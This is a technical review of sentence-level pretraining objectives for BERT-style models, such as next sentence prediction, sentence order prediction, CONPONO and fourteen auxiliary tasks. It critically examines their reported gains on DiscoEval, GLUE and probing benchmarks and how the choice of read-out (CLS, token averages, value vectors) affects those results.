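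The NSP model's 52.0% on SOP needs the same caution. Its head had at least been trained, but only to separate related segments from unrelated ones. The segments in an SOP pair are related in either order, so the head would accept nearly every pair. It could therefore score 50% even if its output depended on order. For example, if it gave every original pair a probability of 0.98 of being a true continuation and every swapped pair 0.90, it would accept them all and be right half the time. Checking which order of each pair gets the higher probability would reveal this sensitivity to order.

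So the result is good evidence that NSP didn't train its head to use order. It is much weaker evidence that the encoder lacks information about order, and another experiment suggests it has some. In *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*, Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019) froze several encoders and trained linear classifiers to tell whether two consecutive sentences were in the right order. With the 12-layer BERT, which had trained on NSP, the classifier reached 68.5%. A BERT that had also trained on sentence ordering tended to do better than ordinary BERT on the test suite that includes this task, according to *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020). Chen and colleagues tested different models from ALBERT and encoded each sentence separately, whereas ALBERT's head reads two segments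 together, but their result shows that an encoder trained on NSP can have usable information about order.

The SOP model's 78.9% accuracy on NSP is harder to interpret than it seems. If its head accepted true pairs 86.5% of the time, the same as its overall SOP accuracy, it must have rejected about 71% of the unrelated pairs. Lan and colleagues presume that it detected broken coherence. But when Google Research's script has only one sentence, and so nothing to swap, it takes the second segment from another document and labels the pair false, even under SOP. If Lan and colleagues used the same rule, their SOP model was trained on some NSP-style pairs.

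### Cues to order

A model can't solve SOP by topic or word overlap, but it can still use cues simpler than understanding. A sentence that starts with *however* or *she* rarely opens a passage. Writers also tend to introduce things before describing them. In one swapped pair from *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (2022), a sentence meaning "It focuses on nineteenth-century European art" comes before the sentence that introduces the museum, Munich's Neue Pinakothek. Chen and colleagues give a similar example from a scientific abstract, where a sentence beginning "These functions include" comes before any mention of functions.

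A model could use such cues without relating the two segments at all. It would only need a score $g$ for how much a segment sounds like a beginning, and could then compare the scores:

$$s(A,B)=g(A)-g(B)$$

If this is positive, the model predicts that the segments are in their original order. In the shared passage, *She came home soaked* gets a low $g$ because it starts with a pronoun, so the model gets the order right without connecting the umbrella, the rain and the wet clothes.

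Chen and colleagues' classifier works in almost exactly this way. Its input is the two sentence vectors and their difference, $[x_1,x_2,x_1-x_2]$. Since it is linear, its score simplifies to

$$w_1^{\top}x_1+w_2^{\top}x_2+w_3^{\top}(x_1-x_2)=(w_1+w_3)^{\top}x_1+(w_2-w_3)^{\top}x_2$$

This is the sum of one number for the first sentence and one for the second, with no term that depends on how the sentences fit together. Accuracy with BERT was still 68.5%. Even InferSent, an older encoder trained on labelled entailment pairs, not neighbouring sentences, reached 62.9%.

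For comparison, one English speaker who ordered 50 pairs from each of three sources averaged 77.3%. (The paper's summary gives 84.7%, but the scores for each source show that this average was swapped with another task's.) On the Wikipedia pairs, the speaker scored 64% and the 24-layer BERT scored 70.4%. With only 50 pairs, that difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat a high ordering score as a sign of deep understanding.

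Single sentences also carry a lot of information about their position. In a related task, a classifier predicted which of five positions a sentence came from, so guessing would score 20%. Using vectors from a small recurrent encoder, it scored 47.3% when given all five sentences and 43.2% when given only the sentence in question, so the other four sentences added only 4.1 percentage points.

None of this proves that ALBERT relied on such cues. Its segments usually contain several sentences, its encoder can compare them word by word, and 86.5% is well above the linear classifiers' accuracy. But the SOP accuracy alone doesn't show how much of it came from comparing the segments. One check would be to have a classifier predict from a single segment whether it came first or second in the original. Any SOP accuracy beyond what can be achieved by combining these predictions for both segments would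 have to come from comparing the segments.

SOP can also become almost as easy as NSP. In *albert_zh*, the developer brightmart reported SOP accuracies of 99.0% and 98.6% for two Chinese versions of ALBERT. The evaluation command in the project's instructions uses the training files, so the models may have seen the test pairs during training. On a Chinese entailment test, these models scored 77.1 and 77.5, slightly below BERT's 77.8. BERT is several times larger, so the comparison is weak evidence about SOP's benefit, but near-perfect SOP accuracy evidently didn't make the models unusually good at inference.

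### Three labels instead of two

Two other teams kept NSP's unrelated pairs and added swapped ones. Their model decides whether the second segment follows the first, precedes it or comes from another document, and each case makes up a third of the training pairs. A model that detects only topic can reach about 67% accuracy by identifying the unrelated pairs and guessing the order of the rest, so it has to use order to do better. The masked words also get somewhat more relevant context than under NSP, about 427 tokens on average in a full input.

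Wang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *StructBERT*, combined this task with a second one, in which the model restores the order of shuffled groups of three words. In averages over eight runs, removing the three-label task lowered MNLI accuracy from 85.4 to 84.1 and the SQuAD 1.1 score from 90.6 to 89.1, while SST-2 stayed at 92.9. This pattern would be expected if the task helps the model relate two texts. However, the researchers don't say whether the reduced model used NSP instead or had no sentence task at all, so the 1.3-point loss on MNLI could be the task's advantage over either.

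Another reason Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) added the reversed pairs in *Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning* is that BERT's results depend on which text comes first in the input. When they reversed the order of the texts in MNLI and QNLI before fine-tuning, BERT's scores fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points, while those of a model trained with three labels changed by only 0.1 in either direction. This looks like a real effect of the objective, though it concerns how the model handles input order more than what it learns about meaning.

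Their model averaged 80.4 on GLUE, compared with BERT's 79.6, and reached 81.0 when they also used segments one sentence further away and softened the labels for those less certain cases. But the BERT scores appear to be those published by Devlin and colleagues, not results from retraining BERT with the new setup, so other training differences may explain part of the gain.

Xu and colleagues also tested their best model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that judge entailment by shared words. For example, *The doctor saw the lawyer* doesn't entail *The lawyer saw the doctor*, although the words are identical. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the model scored 20 points higher than BERT on pairs like this, where the people are swapped. This gain is closer to evidence about meaning than a higher GLUE average is, because word overlap can't give the right answer on these pairs.

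Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that to place *X is beautiful* before *Y loves X*, a model has to track who loves whom, or it might accept *Y is beautiful* instead. But the three-label task never includes that alternative. Its false pairs are reversed or unrelated, and none changes who did what within a sentence, whereas Rezaei and Blanco's negation task directly altered the meaning of the second sentence. The improvement on HANS may be real, but it can be credited to learning sentence order only if a matched BERT trained with the same recipe scores lower.

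## Predicting sentences at a distance, and tests of discourse knowledge

Sentence order prediction (SOP) has two possible answers, and its two segments are always adjacent. Iter, Guu and colleagues set a harder task in *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020). Their model has to pick, from 32 candidates, the passage that is a given number of sentences before or after another. They called the objective CONPONO, for "contrastive position and ordering with negatives", and reported an average of 63.0 on a suite of discourse tests, compared with 57.7 for BERT.

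The released model's advantage over BERT disappeared when another team tested it with a different method of extracting sentence vectors. Results for RoBERTa, which has no sentence-level objective, also varied between studies. It scored far below BERT in one study of discourse and was among the best models in another.

### Choosing the right passage

Iter and colleagues call the starting text the anchor, and the text the model must find is the target. The distance $k$ gives the target's position relative to the anchor. At $k=1$ the target comes directly after the anchor, at $k=2$ it starts one sentence later, and at negative values it comes before the anchor. If every segment were a single sentence and the anchor were *Mara left her umbrella on the train*, the target would be *It rained all afternoon* at $k=1$ and *She came home soaked* at $k=2$. The real anchors had four sentences and the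 targets had three.

The encoder $g$ first runs on the anchor $s_i$ alone, and then on the anchor joined to each candidate $s_j$:

$$c_i=g(s_i),\qquad t_j=g(s_i,s_j)$$

Each run gives one vector. In the joint run, self-attention can compare the two texts word by word. The model then scores each candidate for the distance in question:

$$f_k(s_j,s_i)=\exp\left(t_j^{\top}W_k\,c_i\right)$$

$W_k$ is a learned matrix, and each distance has its own, so the same pair of vectors can score high at $k=1$ and low at $k=2$. The loss is small when the true target takes most of the total score:

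$$L_k=-\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{f_k(s_{i+k},s_i)}{f_k(s_{i+k},s_i)+\sum_{d\in D}f_k(d,s_i)}$$

The set $D$ contains the 31 wrong candidates: 3 "hard negatives" from the same document but at other distances, and 28 random passages from elsewhere in the corpus.

A model that guesses uniformly among the 32 candidates has a loss of 3.47. A model that detects only topic can rule out the 28 random passages but has to guess among the remaining four, which gives an accuracy of 25% and a loss of 1.39. To do much better than that, it has to use position, whereas topic was enough to solve most next sentence prediction (NSP) pairs. Vocabulary won't help much in telling the four apart, because three-sentence targets at $k=1$ and $k=2$ share two of their sentences.

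Iter and colleagues also tried two simpler designs. "Isolated" encoding runs the encoder on the target without the anchor, much as Quick Thoughts did. The "uni-encoder" still encodes the anchor and target together but drops the separate anchor vector, so the score becomes $\exp(t_j^{\top}w_k)$, with one learned vector per distance. This scoring is close to the NSP and SOP heads, but with more classes.

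All versions started from BERT-Base, the published 12-layer BERT, and were trained on books and Wikipedia with a quarter as many segment pairs as BERT. The full model kept masked language modelling (MLM) as a second loss. For comparison, the team continued training BERT-Base with plain order prediction on the same number of pairs.

### The seven DiscoEval tasks

The main test was DiscoEval, a suite by Chen and colleagues that includes the sentence-ordering task discussed with ALBERT. Its seven tasks all probe a frozen encoder.

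| Task | What the classifier must decide |
|---|---|
| Sentence position | Where among five sentences does this one belong? |
| Sentence ordering | Are these two consecutive sentences in the right order? |
| Discourse coherence | Do these six sentences belong together, or did one come from another text? |
| Section prediction | Does this sentence come from a paper's abstract or from its middle? |
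| Explicit relations | Which of 12 relations did a connective, now deleted, express between two sentences? |
| Implicit relations | Which of 11 relations holds between two sentences that had no connective? |
| RST relations | Which relation joins two parts of a document's discourse tree? |

The last three come closest to discourse as linguists study it, because they use labels assigned by trained annotators. In one explicit example, the first sentence says that brokerage firms are producing new advertisements faster than in 1987, and the second says that it remains to be seen whether these will work better. The original text had *But* between them, and the correct label is contrast. Rhetorical structure theory (RST) represents a document as a tree whose leaves are clauses or sentences and whose branching points each have a label such as *cause* or *attribution*.

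The classifiers are linear except in the coherence task, where a linear one barely beat guessing. It scored 52.0% with a small recurrent encoder, and Chen and colleagues raised this to 61.0% by adding a hidden layer. An intruding sentence is out of place only in relation to the others, and a linear classifier can't compare sentences when its input is six vectors placed end to end.

### Gains on ordering and on relations

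BERT-Large, with 24 layers, averaged 58.6 on DiscoEval. The table gives the scores of the smaller models, including a version of CONPONO trained only on adjacent passages.

| Task | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Base | BERT + order prediction | CONPONO, adjacent only | CONPONO, distances up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence position | 53.1 | 38.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 60.7 |
| Sentence ordering | 68.5 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 76.8 |
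| Discourse coherence | 58.9 | 58.4 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Section prediction | 80.3 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| Explicit relations | 41.9 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| Implicit relations | 42.4 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| RST relations | 58.8 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Average | 57.7 | 51.4 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 63.0 |

The best comparison is between CONPONO and the BERT model trained further with order prediction, since both started from the same weights, were trained for the same amount and were evaluated in the same way. CONPONO's average is 2.4 points higher, and about two thirds of that comes from sentence position (+7.0) and sentence ordering (+4.8), which both closely resemble CONPONO's training task. On the annotated relations, CONPONO scores 4.4 points higher on implicit relations, almost the same on explicit ones and 0.7 points lower on RST.

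Compared with the adjacent-only version, predicting at distances up to 2 raised scores by 13.1 points on sentence position and 10.7 on sentence ordering. Scores on the other five tasks rose by between 0.1 and 1.3 points. So the feature that distinguishes CONPONO from earlier objectives made the model much better at recovering order but hardly changed its scores on discourse relations. Distances up to 3 or 4 gave nearly the same average as distances up to 2.

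The gain on implicit relations is the best evidence for something broader. Most of that gain appeared with adjacent passages alone, so it may come from choosing among many candidates. It's also smaller than it looks, because order prediction had lowered BERT's score on this task by 1.9 points, and CONPONO's gain over BERT-Base was 2.5. Iter and colleagues reran the classifiers ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but they didn't repeat the pre-training, so the variation between pre-training seeds is unknown.

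Dropping MLM made the sentence vectors worse, lowering the average to 60.8, with the largest losses on sentence position and coherence. But the model trained without MLM was more accurate at CONPONO's own auxiliary task on held-out text, perhaps because no words were missing from its input.

The team also fine-tuned the models on tasks outside DiscoEval. On the entailment task RTE, BERT-Base scored 66.4, CONPONO 70.0 and BERT with plain order prediction 71.1. RTE has only 277 validation pairs, so the gap between CONPONO and order prediction is three pairs. These scores give no reason to prefer CONPONO's harder task to simple order prediction for entailment. In COPA, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. One question asks whether the women met for coffee because they wanted to catch up or because the café had reopened elsewhere. CONPONO scored 69.0 on COPA, order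 prediction 67.0 and BERT-Base 62.0.

### Connectives and pronouns

Iter and colleagues counted 13 discourse markers, such as *but*, *because* and *then*, in sentence-ordering pairs from Wikipedia to see what cues the models might be using. Markers were 15% more frequent than in the training data among pairs that only CONPONO got right, and 11% more frequent among pairs that only BERT got right. Random samples of the same size varied by about 1%, and the team concluded that both models rely heavily on markers.

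This is plausible, but the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. BERT got every pair in the first group wrong and CONPONO got every pair in the second wrong, so markers were over-represented among each model's errors as well as its successes. The counts show only that the two models disagree more often on pairs with markers. Comparing all of a model's correct answers with all of its errors would be a better test of whether markers help it.

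Iter and colleagues suggest that CONPONO also uses links between pronouns and the things they refer to. In one pair that only CONPONO ordered correctly, the first sentence introduces Black Mountain College and the second begins "It launched". A model could order this pair correctly by connecting *It* to the college, or by using the simpler cue that a sentence starting with a pronoun seldom comes first.

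### Extra training as a rival explanation

The study did not include a model that continued training from BERT with MLM alone. CONPONO and the order-prediction model both had extra training that the published BERT-Base lacked, and more MLM training might have raised BERT-Base's scores too, so CONPONO's 5.3-point lead over BERT-Base can't be attributed to its objective. Its 2.4-point lead over the order-prediction model is easier to attribute to the objective, since both models had the extra training.

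*DeCLUTR* (2020) included the missing control in a related experiment. It continued training RoBERTa with MLM alone, with a contrastive objective alone, and with both. The contrastive objective trains the model to match a span of text to nearby or overlapping spans from the same document. The combination did best, so contrastive training can add something that more MLM training doesn't. But the model encoded each span separately, and the tests covered tasks such as sentiment, entailment and similarity, not discourse.

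DeCLUTR's objective raised RoBERTa's average correlation with human ratings, times 100, from 56.6 to 73.5 on five similarity datasets that use the cosine between vectors directly. Average accuracy on ten probes for properties such as tense, sentence length and word order rose only from 74.2 to 74.7. The objective apparently rearranged the vectors so that similar sentences lay closer together, while the linguistic information that a classifier could recover stayed about the same.

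### The same model under the original protocol

Iter and colleagues took the scores of BERT-Base and BERT-Large from Chen and colleagues, who had extracted representations from the models differently. Chen and colleagues encoded every sentence separately and averaged its [CLS] vectors across all layers. Iter and colleagues encoded pairs of sentences together wherever they could, and for position, ordering and coherence they used only the model's final pooled vector.

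Encoding sentences in pairs matters a great deal for the coherence task, which showed the largest gain. NSP trained BERT to detect unrelated texts when they are encoded together, but the copied BERT scores come from sentences encoded one at a time. CONPONO's classifier received vectors for pairs, so the encoder could detect an out-of-place sentence before the classifier was applied. Plain BERT might have improved in the same way, but Iter and colleagues didn't report its scores with pairs encoded together.

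The gain was also mostly confined to one source of text. On six-sentence passages from Wikipedia, BERT-Large scored 65.1%, BERT with order prediction 88.8% and CONPONO 89.2%. On technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, BERT-Large scored 54.2% and the other two models 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One English speaker got 98% right on the Wikipedia passages and 74% on the chats.

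In *Augmenting BERT-style Models with Predictive Coding to Improve Discourse-level Representations*, Araujo, Villa and colleagues (2021) ran the released CONPONO model through the original DiscoEval code. With sentences encoded separately, CONPONO's seven scores averaged 58.5 and BERT-Base's averaged 58.6. CONPONO's coherence score fell from 72.9 to 58.6, and its sentence-position score fell from 60.7 to 54.5. Its scores on implicit and RST relations each fell by more than 3 points.

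One explanation is that CONPONO changed how the model compares two passages when it processes them together. Vectors of sentences encoded separately would then show little of the benefit, because attention cannot connect the sentences. Another possibility is that averaging over layers dilutes a change concentrated near the top of the network. The two protocols differ in both respects, and neither team varied them one at a time. In any case, CONPONO's sentence vectors do not always have an advantage over BERT's.

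The repeat also indicates how precise these scores are. Chen and colleagues reported 57.7 for BERT-Base, 0.9 points lower than Araujo and colleagues found with nominally the same method. That gap is as large as the difference between BERT-Base and BERT-Large in the original study.

Araujo and colleagues added four tasks on scientific text, where the pattern was nearly the reverse. CONPONO scored higher than BERT at naming the relation between two clauses (68.8 against 64.9) but lower at detecting scrambled sentences (83.6 against 86.9). This is some evidence that CONPONO learns discourse relations. But a model with a good grasp of both order and relations should do well on both kinds of task, and CONPONO's strengths change with the dataset and the read-out.

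### Probing seven released models

In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) used the same seven probing tasks to compare seven released models layer by layer. BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA are encoders, and ELECTRA is trained mainly to detect replaced words. GPT-2 predicts each word from those before it. BART and T5 pair an encoder with a second network that generates text, and are trained to repair damaged passages.

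The table shows the score at the best of the 12 layers for four of the models. Most scores are accuracies, but the segmentation task uses F1 and the ordering task uses a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the next sentence from four | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Put 3 to 7 shuffled sentences in order | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
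| Choose the missing connective | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Find which of two units carries the main point | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Name the RST relation | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Split text into discourse units | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Choose the ending of a story | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Picking the next sentence was easy for nearly every model, including RoBERTa, which wasn't trained on NSP. The wrong options came from other news articles, so topic was usually enough to identify the right one. Putting sentences in order was hard for all seven models. The correlations peaked at around 0.4 and fell as the number of sentences grew. ALBERT, the only one trained with SOP, peaked at 0.33 and dropped to 0.13 in its last layer. It is much smaller than the others, so the result can't be attributed to SOP. But learning to order two segments evidently didn't give ALBERT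 vectors from which a classifier could easily order several sentences.

RoBERTa and BART's encoder had the best averages across all tasks, largely because they were far ahead at splitting text into discourse units, which is mostly a matter of finding clause boundaries. RoBERTa may have been helped by keeping capital letters, since the BERT that Koto and colleagues used converts all text to lower case. BERT's best score was higher than RoBERTa's on four of the seven tasks, including connectives and RST relations, the two that involve naming a relation between statements.

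### Why RoBERTa's ranking reversed

In the CONPONO study, RoBERTa scored 51.4 on DiscoEval, 6.3 points below BERT. It was 14.4 points behind on sentence position and 14.7 behind on RST relations. Koto and colleagues' results make it hard to believe that RoBERTa did worse because dropping NSP had deprived it of discourse knowledge.

Iter and colleagues used RoBERTa's [CLS] vector, which is untrained because RoBERTa was pre-trained with MLM alone, without the NSP objective that trained BERT's. Koto and colleagues instead averaged RoBERTa's token vectors and tested all its layers. For BERT and ALBERT, they used [CLS], as is usual.

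The appendix to DeCLUTR compares the two read-outs more directly, using the same frozen models for both. It covers the ten linguistic probes and a set of application tasks such as sentiment and similarity.

| Model | Probes, [CLS] | Probes, token average | Applications, [CLS] | Applications, token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (with NSP) | 69.6 | 73.4 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| ALBERT (with SOP) | 69.9 | 74.8 | 58.8 | 69.4 |
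| RoBERTa (neither) | 66.9 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |

On the probes, RoBERTa scores 2.7 points lower than BERT with [CLS] and 1.2 points higher with the token average. A researcher who tried only one read-out would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model carries more linguistic information. Averaging improved every score in the table. *TransformerRanker* (2024), a tool for choosing among pre-trained models, also averages tokens by default because some pre-training objectives don't use [CLS].

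The application scores complicate this explanation, because RoBERTa's supposedly neglected [CLS] vector beat BERT's by 5 points and ALBERT's did worst. All three scored below fastText's averaged word vectors, which scored 68.8. Training [CLS] on NSP or SOP evidently makes it better for some purposes and worse for others. RoBERTa's result on DiscoEval therefore probably comes from using the [CLS] vector to represent the sentence, but nobody has confirmed this by running the same tasks with token averages.

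Du, Ott and colleagues (2020) show more clearly how much information a read-out can miss in *General Purpose Text Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models for Scalable Inference*. They froze the 24-layer RoBERTa and trained classifiers on 14 tasks. The average accuracy was 75.5 with the [CLS] vector, which they describe as "mostly unused" in RoBERTa's pre-training, and 77.7 with the token average. Learning separate attention weights over the tokens for each task raised the average to 83.3. Applying the same method to vectors averaged over 16 layers gave 85.5, and fine-tuning the entire model gave 90.5.

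On the entailment task MNLI, the frozen model's accuracy rose from 55.7 with [CLS] to 83.1 with learned attention over the averaged layers. Some of that increase comes from the attention module, which was trained on MNLI's labels. Even so, a 27-point difference from one set of weights is many times larger than the gains researchers usually attribute to an auxiliary objective.

Du and colleagues also found that the difference between read-outs nearly vanished once training had given [CLS] a use. After they trained RoBERTa on the other labelled tasks and froze it again, [CLS] scored 85.9 on the held-out task and the token average scored 86.0.

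### Attention values as sentence vectors

All these read-outs use hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried self-attention's value vectors instead. They averaged the value vectors of every token from a selected group of layers and used the result to represent the sentence, without further training.

They tested this on Llama-2 and Qwen-3, large language models that predict the next word. Over 14 tasks, Llama-2's values averaged 52.3, compared with 33.1 for hidden states from the same layers. Using hidden states from the last layer and giving later tokens more weight raised the hidden-state score to 40.5. Qwen-3's values also beat its hidden states, by 51.6 to 32.9.

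Their explanation is that next-word training ties hidden states too closely to the next word. If two sentences on different subjects are both likely to be followed by *done*, their final hidden states will be similar. In a separate test, hidden states were 15 to 20 percentage points better than values at predicting the next word, while values were better at predicting later words.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that values encode sentence meaning better. This can't mean that values contain more information, because a layer computes them from the hidden states below it. In their models each value is $v_n=\text{LN}(x_n)W_V$, where $x_n$ is the hidden state at token $n$, LN rescales it to a standard size and $W_V$ is a fixed matrix. Averaging over the $N$ tokens in a sentence gives

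$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n v_n=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \text{LN}(x_n)\right)W_V$$

At any single layer, then, the averaged value is a linear function of the averaged, rescaled hidden state, so a linear classifier can in principle find in that hidden state anything it can find in the averaged value. $W_V$ changes how much each direction counts in the cosine similarity between two sentences.

The scores fit this account. On STS-B, which compares vectors by cosine similarity alone, Llama-2's values scored 63.0 and its hidden states 12.3. When a classifier was trained on the vectors to sort texts by emotion, values scored 39.9 and hidden states 38.9. Fine-tuning the models to match related texts also removed most of the difference. Llama-2 then averaged 62.1 with values and 61.3 with hidden states, while Qwen-3 did slightly better with hidden states (61.4) than with values (60.8).

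Zhang and colleagues didn't test BERT or any other masked language model. Those models also use hidden states to predict individual words, so values might make better sentence vectors in them too. If so, the rankings of BERT, RoBERTa and CONPONO could change again.

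## Fourteen auxiliary tasks under one recipe

The studies of next sentence prediction (NSP), sentence order prediction (SOP) and CONPONO used different data, training lengths and tests, so their gains are hard to compare. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz made a more even comparison in the same 2020 paper that tested NSP's split inputs. They added fourteen auxiliary tasks to masked language modelling (MLM), one at a time, and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. A task adapted from Quick Thoughts, in which the model matches each passage with its continuation, gave the best GLUE average, 80.3 against 78.8 for MLM alone.

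As in the split-input experiment, every model was the size of BERT-Base and trained on 10 billion tokens. Training one model took about six days on four GPUs. The researchers fine-tuned each model on eight GLUE tasks with three learning rates and kept the best result for each task. They considered only auxiliary tasks that work on any unlabelled text, generate no text and need at most one extra classification layer, which ruled out Skip-Thoughts. They didn't tune the weight of each auxiliary loss, although the losses have different ranges, so a task may have done badly only because its loss was too large or too small relative to the MLM loss.

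### What the tasks ask for

| Type | Task | What the model must predict | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word properties | Term frequency | How often does this token occur in the rest of the document? | 79.2 |
| | TF-IDF | The same, with more weight on words that are rare in other documents | 79.4 |
| | Capitalisation | Did this token have a capital letter? | 78.2 |
| | Token length | How long is this token? | 78.4 |
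| Damaged text | Boundary objective | Which token is hidden here, judging by the outputs on either side? | 78.4 |
| | Trigram shuffling | What was the original order of these three tokens? | 78.5 |
| | Token corruption | Is this token an insertion, a replacement or out of place? | 78.7 |
| | Sentence corruption | Does this sentence contain any such token? | 78.0 |
| Two passages | NSP | Does the second follow the first or come from another document? | 77.5 |
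| | Adjacent sentence prediction | Does it follow, precede or come from another document? | 79.0 |
| | SOP | Are the two in their original order? | 79.1 |
| | Sentence distance | Does it follow, come from elsewhere in the document or from another one? | 78.7 |
| Matching | Quick Thoughts variant | Which passage in the batch continues this one? | 80.3 |
| | FastSent variant | None; the model brings a passage's [CLS] vector close to its neighbour's token vectors | 80.0 |

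Several of the word tasks go back to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), who introduced *ERNIE 2.0*, a Baidu model with seven pre-training tasks. They reasoned that capitalised words often have a specific meaning, and that a word repeated throughout a document is either very common in general or closely related to the document's topic. TF-IDF separates the two. It usually multiplies a word's frequency in the document by $\log(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. In a story about Mara's umbrella, *the* would have a high term frequency but a TF-IDF near zero, while *umbrella* would have a high TF-IDF.

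### The Quick Thoughts variant

The model receives a batch of, say, 32 passages, in which passage 17 continues passage 1, passage 18 continues passage 2, and so on. It encodes each passage separately. Let $h_i$ be the [CLS] vector of the $i$-th opening passage and $k_j$ that of the $j$-th continuation. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz score a pair by the cosine between the two vectors, which in the standard form gives

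$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{\exp\left(\cos(h_i,k_j)\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{16}\exp\left(\cos(h_i,k_m)\right)},\qquad L_{\text{QT}}=-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\log p(i\mid i)$$

Logeswaran and Lee's original Quick Thoughts used two encoders with separate weights, so the score for passage A followed by passage B could differ from the score for B followed by A. The BERT variant uses one encoder and scores the pair by cosine, which is the same in either order. The auxiliary loss therefore can't teach the model which passage came first.

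The wrong candidates may also be easier to rule out. Logeswaran and Lee filled each batch with consecutive sentences from a book, so the wrong answers came from nearby text. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz don't say where the other passages in their batches came from. If those passages came from unrelated documents, the model could usually find the continuation by topic alone, as in NSP.

Unlike NSP, though, this loss may keep training the encoder after the task has become easy. A cosine can't exceed 1 or fall below −1. If the cosines enter the formula without a scaling factor, and the paper mentions none, the correct continuation can never get a probability above

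$$\frac{e}{e+15e^{-1}}\approx 0.33$$

The model can rank every continuation correctly and still lower its loss by moving the vectors of neighbouring passages closer together.

### The FastSent variant

Hill and colleagues' original FastSent used a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so raising the probability of the right words lowered that of all the others. The BERT variant compares the [CLS] vector of each passage with every token vector in the neighbouring passage, and the loss falls as those cosine similarities approach 1. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz describe no wrong candidates, so the right tokens have nothing to compete with.

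A model could therefore reduce this loss without learning anything about sentences, by making all its output vectors point in nearly the same direction. The MLM loss doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose training adds the same large vector $a$ to every output $h_i$. The score for word $v$ becomes

$$(h_i+a)^{\top}w_v=h_i^{\top}w_v+a^{\top}w_v$$

If $a^{\top}w_v$ is the same for every word, it cancels in the softmax, so the word predictions don't change while all the cosines move towards 1. The paper doesn't report cosines between unrelated passages, which would show whether this happened.

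### Gains and losses across GLUE

The averages hide large changes in opposite directions. The table shows six of the eight GLUE tasks for the baseline and nine of the auxiliary tasks. The averages also include the other two GLUE tasks, the paraphrase tests MRPC and QQP.

| Added task | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MLM only) | 80.3 | 86.7 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 78.8 |
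| Capitalisation | 81.1 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 48.0 | 85.8 | 57.8 | 78.2 |
| Term frequency | 81.5 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 46.8 | 87.0 | 62.1 | 79.2 |
| TF-IDF | 81.2 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 46.7 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 79.4 |
| Sentence corruption | 80.4 | 87.6 | 90.4 | 46.6 | 85.3 | 59.2 | 78.0 |
| NSP | 79.9 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 48.3 | 84.0 | 58.1 | 77.5 |
| Adjacent sentence prediction | 80.4 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 42.2 | 86.9 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
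| SOP | 80.9 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 44.1 | 87.4 | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| Quick Thoughts variant | 81.6 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 55.6 | 86.2 | 63.5 | 80.3 |
| FastSent variant | 81.9 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 55.1 | 86.6 | 59.2 | 80.0 |

SOP raised the entailment score on RTE by 5.5 points and lowered the grammar score on CoLA by 7.4. Adjacent sentence prediction had larger effects in both directions. Both tasks' average scores are within 0.3 points of the baseline, so a reader who saw only the averages would think the tasks did almost nothing.

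CoLA also determines which task ranks first. Twelve of the fourteen tasks lowered the CoLA score, and the two matching tasks raised it. Averaged over the other seven GLUE tasks, adjacent sentence prediction is first (84.3), followed by TF-IDF and SOP (both 84.1), and the Quick Thoughts variant is fourth (83.9). These differences are too small to establish a ranking. But the Quick Thoughts variant's overall lead depends on CoLA, which tests whether single sentences are acceptable English, and that is an odd basis for calling it the best objective for sentence meaning.

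### How much the averages can support

Training all fifteen models several times would have taken too much compute, so Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz repeated runs for only three recipes and applied the largest standard deviation, 0.273 points, to every model. They highlighted averages at least two standard deviations, or about 0.55 points, above the MLM baseline. The two matching tasks easily exceed that threshold, and TF-IDF exceeds it by a few hundredths of a point. Term frequency, SOP and adjacent sentence prediction fall below it, although the paper's abstract lists all six tasks as outperforming MLM.

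The threshold is also too lenient, because it treats the baseline as exact when 78.8 is the result of one run. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times0.273=0.39$, and doubling that gives a threshold of 0.77 points. The gains of the FastSent variant (1.1) and the Quick Thoughts variant (1.5) still exceed it, but TF-IDF's gain (0.6) does not. With fourteen tasks, a false positive is also fairly likely. Even if the baseline were exact and no task had any effect, there would be about a 28% chance of at least one clearing the original threshold.

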